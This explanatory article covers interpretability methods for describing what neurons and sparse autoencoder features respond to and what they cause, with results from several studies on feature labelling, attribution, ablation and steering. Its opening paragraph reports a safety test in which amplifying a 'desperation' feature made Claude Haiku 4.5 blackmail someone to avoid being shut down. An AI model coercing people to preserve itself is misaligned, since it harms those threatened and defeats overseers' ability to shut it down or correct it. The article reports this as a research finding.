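In a safety test, several features of Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to represent desperation. Only one of them fed into features about acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, while amplifying the others did not.

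### Descriptions from weights alone

A unit's weights can also suggest which words activate it. In *Circuit Insights*, WeightLens compares the vector that a transcoder feature reads with the model's vector for each input token, and keeps the tokens that match unusually closely. It adds words from the descriptions of earlier features with strong connections to this one. It then runs each candidate word through the model and discards those that do not activate the feature. The description can also list the words that the feature promotes, but WeightLens has no similar check for these. The method works best for features that respond to particular words regardless of context.

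In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how many SAE features promote a clear group of words. They counted a feature if its top ten words had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met all three conditions. That share depends on the cutoffs, which they set at the median values of one layer in each model.

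In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in early layers promoted a clear group of words, but over half of those in the final layer did. The words that activate a feature often formed clear groups in early layers, but almost never did after the first third of the model. Promoted words are therefore a poor way to describe early features in such a model.

Liu and Deng checked the predictions by setting 100 features per layer to zero. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, this changed the score of the feature's top word more than zeroing a similarly strong feature with no clear word group. This shows that later layers do not simply cancel the predicted effect, but promoting the word may not be the feature's most important effect. A feature can also change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, without promoting any recognisable word.

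### Tracing the causes of a particular answer

An attribution graph shows which units contributed to one answer and how they affected one another. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the labelling of these graphs. For each unit, ADAG estimates how much every input token contributed to its activation and how much the unit contributed to each possible next token:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{activation} \times \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial\,\text{activation}}.$$

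The second factor is the rate at which the logit changes with the activation. ADAG groups units with similar contributions, and a language model writes separate input and output descriptions for each group. A simulator then scores both descriptions, as in the simulation score.

The method captures a neuron's effects on predictions at later tokens, which top inputs and promoted words can miss. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was active at a token before the one where the model made its prediction.

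On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", ADAG's input descriptions scored about the same as human ones (0.774 and 0.779), and its output descriptions scored higher than the human ones (0.812 and 0.648). The comparison covers only eight groups of units, and ADAG has an advantage because it uses the same score to choose each description from several candidates.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a "Despair" feature in an image network that was most active on a patch of floor but was activated by a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, so a label based on the most active region would have been wrong. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on hidden neurons' contributions to the output instead of their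 activations, so that a neuron that is active but doesn't influence the output has little weight.

### Agents that link the cause to the effect

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an AI agent that writes three descriptions of an SAE feature: what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are connected. DAFI tests the input description on matching texts and near misses. To test the output description, it changes the feature's activation in texts that normally activate it, then checks whether the description fits the tokens that rise and excludes those that fall. A language model rates the connection from 1 to 5. DAFI can revise a description that fails and collect new evidence for up to ten rounds.

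On 100 features from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% for inputs, compared with 78.3% for the earlier agent SAGE. For outputs, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. DAFI revises its descriptions using the same measures it is scored on, so its scores are probably somewhat inflated. It also used about 157 times as many language-model tokens per feature as TokenChange. Testing features in their normal contexts is still a sensible improvement on testing them in random passages.

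Liu and colleagues then examined 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed:

| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism → "Malibu", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" → British forms such as "whilst" |

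The line between the first two groups is subjective. Someone could reasonably call tourism and holiday destinations the same concept, which would lower Liu and colleagues' figure of 70.7% for features with different inputs and outputs. But a researcher would still not know from an input label that amplifying the tourism feature promotes the names of particular places.

### Features whose effect changes with the context

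Even a careful description of how a neuron or feature affects the output may hold only for some texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in all the logits. Few features in Gemma 2 2B had a consistent effect.

The team distinguished features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, from features that help with an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. The effects of the fact features more often had some structure, though usually in several directions, while the effects of the operation features were mostly scattered.

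We would expect this from a feature that helps repeat earlier words, since removing it lowers the score of "apple" in one text and "table" in another. Averaging over many texts, as TokenChange does, would almost erase the effect. "Helps copy the word that followed this phrase before" would describe the feature much better than any list of promoted words.

### When suppressing a unit gives the wrong answer

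Suppressing a unit can also make its effect look smaller than it is, because other units compensate. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed attention heads, which move information between tokens, and found that later components partly made up for the loss, though the process was noisy.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensation comes from units that already oppose the removed one, not from units that switch on after the removal. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the model's preference for the correct answer, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1. Removing the first neuron also removes the opposition, so the preference falls by only 3.

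They tested this with true and false versions of the same statement in four language models. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one version and $a'$ on the other, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to $v$ gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later unit $r$ should then follow a straight line:

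$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the unit opposes the neuron's signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ well. The proportion of opposing units may differ for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

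The formula also shows why setting a neuron to zero can be misleading. Suppose its activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, with a midpoint of 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (2 − 6) = −2, which reverses the signal at twice its normal strength. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which doubles the signal. Setting the neuron to 4 would remove the signal in both cases. When suppression has a surprising effect or none, it is worth trying several activation levels and checking how later units respond.

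### Whether a label should state the cause, the effect or both

A label used to find texts or images needs to state what activates the unit. If someone uses a unit to flag messages about medicine, its effect on the next word the model predicts doesn't matter.

Steering means changing a unit's activation to influence the output, so it requires a label that describes the unit's effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores each feature on how well the words it promotes match the inputs that activate it, and on how well they match its real effect on generated text. Features that strongly matched their effect steered much better, while those that strongly matched their inputs were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant.

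Liu and colleagues compared this output score with DAFI's descriptions on 500 pairs of concepts and features. Choosing features with DAFI gave results 30.5% better than choosing them by output score and 23.2% better than using every feature. In this test, choosing by output score did slightly worse than using every feature, so trying a feature on the intended task is safer than relying on the score alone.

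Someone who wants to delete or edit a unit needs the input part of the label to tell which texts the change will affect, and the output part to tell how. Someone investigating why a model gave a particular answer also needs to test the unit on that prompt, since a unit can be active without contributing to the answer.

A label is best written with what activates the feature and what the feature does to the output kept separate, and with the evidence for the effect included. For Feature B, a useful label would be "Activates on green in code and colour questions. Suppressing it changes the answer about grass from green to red." The label "Green feature" would not distinguish it from Feature A.
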